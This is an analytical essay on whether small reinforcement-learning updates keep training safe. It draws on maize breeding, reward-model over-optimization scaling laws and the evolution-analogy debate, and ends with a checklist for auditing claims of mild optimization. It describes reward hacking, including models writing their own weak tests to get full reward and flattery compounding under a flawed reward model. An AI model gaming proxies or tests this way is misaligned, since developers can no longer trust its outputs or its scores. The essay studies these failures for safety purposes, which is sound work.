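But choosing what to measure does not fully determine the result. One practical aim of the maize experiment was better food and animal feed, but the proteins that increased most were the alpha-zeins, which, as Heller points out, lack several essential amino acids. As protein in the high-protein line rose by 4.1 percentage points between generations 67 and 99, starch fell from 33% to 23% of the kernel. A century of consistent selection increased the protein the breeders measured, and it also magnified these side effects.

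When a training objective stays fixed, the effects of its flaws also accumulate. Suppose a reward model scores flattering answers slightly higher, enough to raise their log-odds by 0.01 per update, and 1% of answers are flattering at the start. Flattering answers then make up 7% of the total after 200 updates and 80% after 600.

If the objective can be revised, developers can interrupt this. If they notice the flattery after 200 updates and correct the reward model so that it treats both kinds of answer equally, the share stays at 7%. To get back to 1%, they would have to spend another 200 updates penalising flattery as strongly as it was rewarded, or reload an earlier copy of the model. However, changing the objective too often also cancels gains the developers wanted to keep.

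However, developers can correct only the flaws they notice. OpenAI's metrics, for example, did not show GPT-4o's flattery during training. If a reward model has two flaws of equal strength and the developers find one after 200 updates, selection on that flaw reverses, but the other continues to compound and reaches 80% by update 600.

Revision can even favour flaws that are harder to see. If graders learn to penalise obvious flattery, subtle flattery still earns the extra reward and now has less competition.

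How much revision helps therefore depends on what developers measure besides the objective. For example, the maize breeders analysed some ears from the oil lines for protein and some from the protein lines for oil in every generation. Neither result affected which seeds they planted, but Dudley could use the records to show that protein had risen from 11% to about 15% in both oil lines over 70 generations, although nobody had selected for it.

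## Checking the claim that small steps keep training safe

People who argue that small steps keep training safe reason from the size of one update to the behaviour of the finished model. If each step barely changes a well-behaved model, they expect the result to be well behaved too. The rebuttal has three premises:

1. Each step is mild.
2. Mild steps in a consistent direction add up to strong optimization.
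3. Strong optimization of a proxy can give developers less of what they want, even while the proxy score keeps rising.

The first premise is about a particular training run, so evolution can't support it, and it isn't always true. In the maths runs by Li and colleagues, one update was equivalent to a selection coefficient of between 0.7% and 26%. The evolutionary record strongly supports the second premise, since weak selection has greatly changed wild populations, bacteria and human genes. For the third premise, evolution offers one famous but disputed example, which is that people use contraception although selection favoured having children. Training provides better evidence for this premise.

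### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimized language models against each proxy with RL (PPO) and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and leaves the weights unchanged.

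The gold score rose at first under both methods and could later fall while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, fits these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later damage. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

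Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. Under RL, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. But RL also uses far more KL to achieve the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimize. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

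Their RL runs also support the second premise. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when the steps point the same way, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the step size were halved and the run followed the same path, the peak would therefore come after about twice as many steps.

In favour of small steps, Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's limit on each round of updates seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty for leaving the starting model, though they couldn't explain why. In their runs, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. But Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, so the disagreement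 remains open.

Later work extends these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

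σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons justifies increasing K by only about 6 nats.

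Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit this pattern well, though for the smallest proxy, a gain proportional to ln M fit almost as well as the predicted square root. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so we can't yet assume that the same limit describes RL runs.

### Why the true reward can fall

Suppose a model can divide up to 10 units of effort between accuracy and polish. The true reward is 2 × accuracy + polish, and the proxy is accuracy + 2 × polish. Training starts with both at zero and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

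At first, effort on accuracy and polish both increase, and so do the proxy and the true reward. When the model reaches its limit of 10 units of effort, 3.3 go to accuracy and 6.7 to polish, and the true reward is 13.3. The proxy can now rise only if polish replaces accuracy. By the end, all 10 units go to polish, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20, and the true reward has fallen to 10. Smaller steps would not change this path.

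*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* extends this picture to RL environments with a finite number of states and actions. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and training has to turn each time it runs into a side. The true reward may start to fall at any of these turns, and the risk grows as training continues. If developers know how far the proxy's direction can differ from that of the true reward, they can calculate the latest point at which they can stop and be certain that the true reward hasn't started to fall.

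In the discussion of that work, John Wentworth objected that real proxies usually fail in a different way. When the British offered a bounty on dead snakes, people began farming snakes, and the number of dead snakes was no longer a good measure of what the British wanted. A developer who doesn't foresee that kind of failure can't calculate when to stop. Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. Both seem right about the rule's practical value, but the geometry still shows that over-optimization doesn't require a large step.

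### Why a small total distance can fail too

Limiting the total distance from the starting model is a better safeguard than limiting each step, but it can also fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

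For example, suppose the starting model produces an answer with an error above x with probability 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 20, with a KL of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average reward would again rise by about 20, but the KL would be 0.00015 nats. None of these answers has to be useful, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while KL approaches zero and utility stays the same.

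If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, the utility of the best policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty, provided that utility has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, too little to make the exploit worthwhile. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of utility, and that future reward models may have heavier tails. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and RL may not find them. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a pass/fail score, rules out this failure.

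### Experiments on step size and run length

A lower learning rate also shortens the total distance unless the run is longer to compensate, which makes experiments on step size hard to interpret. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained three sizes of model to summarise texts, with and without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Most runs without the penalty used a bonus for varied output instead.

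| Model size (parameters) | With reference penalty, learning rate 0.000001 | No reference penalty, 0.000001 | No reference penalty, 0.0000001 | No reference penalty, 0.00000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable | – |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Over-optimized | Over-optimized |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable | – |

Smaller steps clearly helped two of the models. The third over-optimized even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a reference penalty, and a clipping range of 0.0001 didn't prevent this either. In the runs without the penalty, the KL between successive policies kept growing, so a low learning rate did not keep the steps equally small. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be partly due to chance.

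In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 RL runs on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most of the runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own weak tests. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited the loophole. This step depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of outputs per problem, and a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach it sooner. With a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, the typical run apparently ended before reaching this step.

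Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that adds up changes in the log-odds of cheating, scaled by the learning rate. After they fitted it to runs of a small model, it predicted when cheating would take over in a larger one with a typical error of 11%. Predicting this from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 24%. This is good evidence that a harmful behaviour can build up fairly predictably over many updates. It also suggests that a lower learning rate can keep a run safe if the run is short enough.

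A reference penalty can also do harm. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training made cheating rarer than it was in the starting model. A strong penalty pulled the model back towards its starting behaviour, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting model behaves better than it would after ordinary training.

The third premise also doesn't hold for every proxy. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, and extended RL to 2,000 steps, twice the usual number. The training reward and the ratings of a separate AI judge rose together, though the ratings fell slightly after step 1,500, from 3.6 to 3.5. A good proxy can apparently remain useful under a lot of optimization, but the judge may have missed flaws that a person would notice.

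### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Evolution is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, they argue that evolution optimized people for reproduction, people use condoms anyway, and there is no reason to expect training to go better.

If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says that gradient descent adjusts every parameter and learns far more from a thousand batches than selection does in a thousand generations. It argues that this difference makes the problem worse. Selection had to work through a small genome, and making people who really are friendly was a simple way to make people who seem friendly. Gradient descent has less need for that solution because it has room to store a huge number of separate conversational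 patterns. The piece also warns against broad biological analogies and recommends care even with narrow ones.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist accepts that evolution and gradient-based training differ but denies that the differences affect his conclusion. An optimist answers that evolution rewarded only reproduction, while developers can specify billions of desired outputs. She adds that RL often includes a KL penalty and that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining. He replies that the model looks good because training selected it for looking good to people. Gao and colleagues found that a proxy score can be misleading, which partly supports him, but they also found a long stretch in which both the proxy reward and the reward it stood in for rose.

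Thomas Kwa, lead author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, lists several advantages of gradient training. It acts on weights, which affect behaviour more directly than genes do, and it combines lessons from many episodes in one model. Developers can also train against deliberate attacks, inspect a model's reasoning and change the data when they notice a problem. If a model did something terrible but survivable, they could train it on many examples of how to behave in such situations. Animal breeders would have to wait generations for suitable mutations, which might also do other damage. Kwa thinks these advantages give developers a better chance of keeping up with new problems, but he doesn't think they are decisive.

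One reply is that faster feedback doesn't make a crude process more precise, and that developers who fix one problem will still be training on a proxy with unintended side effects. Another is that humans also faced a kind of adversarial training, from ideas that spread by diverting people from having children, and still didn't come to want to maximize their reproduction. Both replies count against the hope that faster correction is enough, but they don't refute Kwa's more modest point, because a flaw does less harm if developers correct it early.

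Other critics reject the analogy altogether. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that most of what animals learn dies with them. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a defender of the analogy lists facts about training that could have been predicted from evolution. For example, models overfit much as species over-specialise, and learning rates and mutation rates both have a broad optimum. The writer 1a3orn replies that people found these parallels only after the facts were known, and that anyone who knows a little about deep learning can make better predictions without them. Learning rates usually work best when they fall during training, and 1a3orn knows of no such pattern in evolution. The defender points out that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, but this parallel was also found after the fact.

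1a3orn is probably right that evolution is a poor guide to the details of training. But the case against relying on small steps doesn't need evolution to be a good guide, because we can see directly in RL runs that small updates add up. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to predict what a trained AI will want, which is much harder to establish.

### How to check a claim of mild optimization

Anyone who hears that a training run was mild can ask five questions:

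1. What is the unit? A learning rate or clipping range is not enough. A change in the log-odds of some behaviour is more informative, as is a KL divergence per token or per answer.
2. Does the figure describe one step or the whole run?
3. From which model did the developers measure the distance? If they reset the reference model, the useful figure is the distance from the model before the first stage.
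4. How consistent was the direction? To estimate this, divide the square root of the whole run's KL by the number of steps times the square root of one step's KL. The result is about 1 if all the steps point the same way and about 1/√T if the directions of T steps are random.
5. How many runs were there, and how did the developers choose between them? Keeping the run with the best proxy score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models.

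The reference model matters because resetting it can improve results as well as hide how far the policy has moved. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared reset intervals in runs of 1,500 steps and found that longer intervals gave more true reward for the same KL. A developer may therefore have good reasons to let the policy move further before each reset.

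Suppose a company describes its RL as mild because each update had a KL of 0.000001 nats per answer. The run had four stages of 1,000 updates each, and the company reset the reference model after each stage. Every stage ended with a KL of 0.25 nats from its own reference, but the final policy's KL from the original model was 2.25 nats.

If the updates had gone in random directions, the total would have been about 0.004 nats. Their consistency is √2.25 / (4,000 × 0.001), or about 0.38, compared with 0.016 for random directions. The share of flattering answers rose from 2% to 20%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. This is 0.0006 per update, equivalent to a selection coefficient of 0.06%. Each step was therefore much weaker than selection on a typical variant in the ancient-DNA study, but the whole run made flattery ten times as common.

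The company also tried 16 versions of the run and kept the one with the highest proxy score. By the best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, this choice adds at most 1.8 nats of selection. That figure is per run, so it can't be added to the 2.25 nats per answer, but the choice still favours any version whose flaws raise its proxy score.

To find out whether the change did harm, the company needs a measure that it didn't use in training or in choosing the run. Lambert describes how Yuntao Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each part, using one for RL and the other as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the score from the reward model used for RL no longer came with gains in the score from the test model. This test can miss errors that both halves of the data share, so the company should also ask people to check some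 of the answers.

Now suppose another company makes only 100 updates of the same size, in a single run. This company can reasonably say that its small steps kept the change small. Even if all the updates point the same way, the final policy is only about 0.01 nats from the original model. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to limit gains also limits losses. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, average quality can fall by at most √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14 standard deviations. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers can rise to at most about 2.7%.

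However, the same 0.01 nats would allow a one-in-a-million behaviour to become about 1,600 times as common. A policy gradient is very unlikely to do this in 100 updates, because it raises the probability of rare outputs so slowly. But if a single answer could cause serious harm, the company should test for that behaviour directly.
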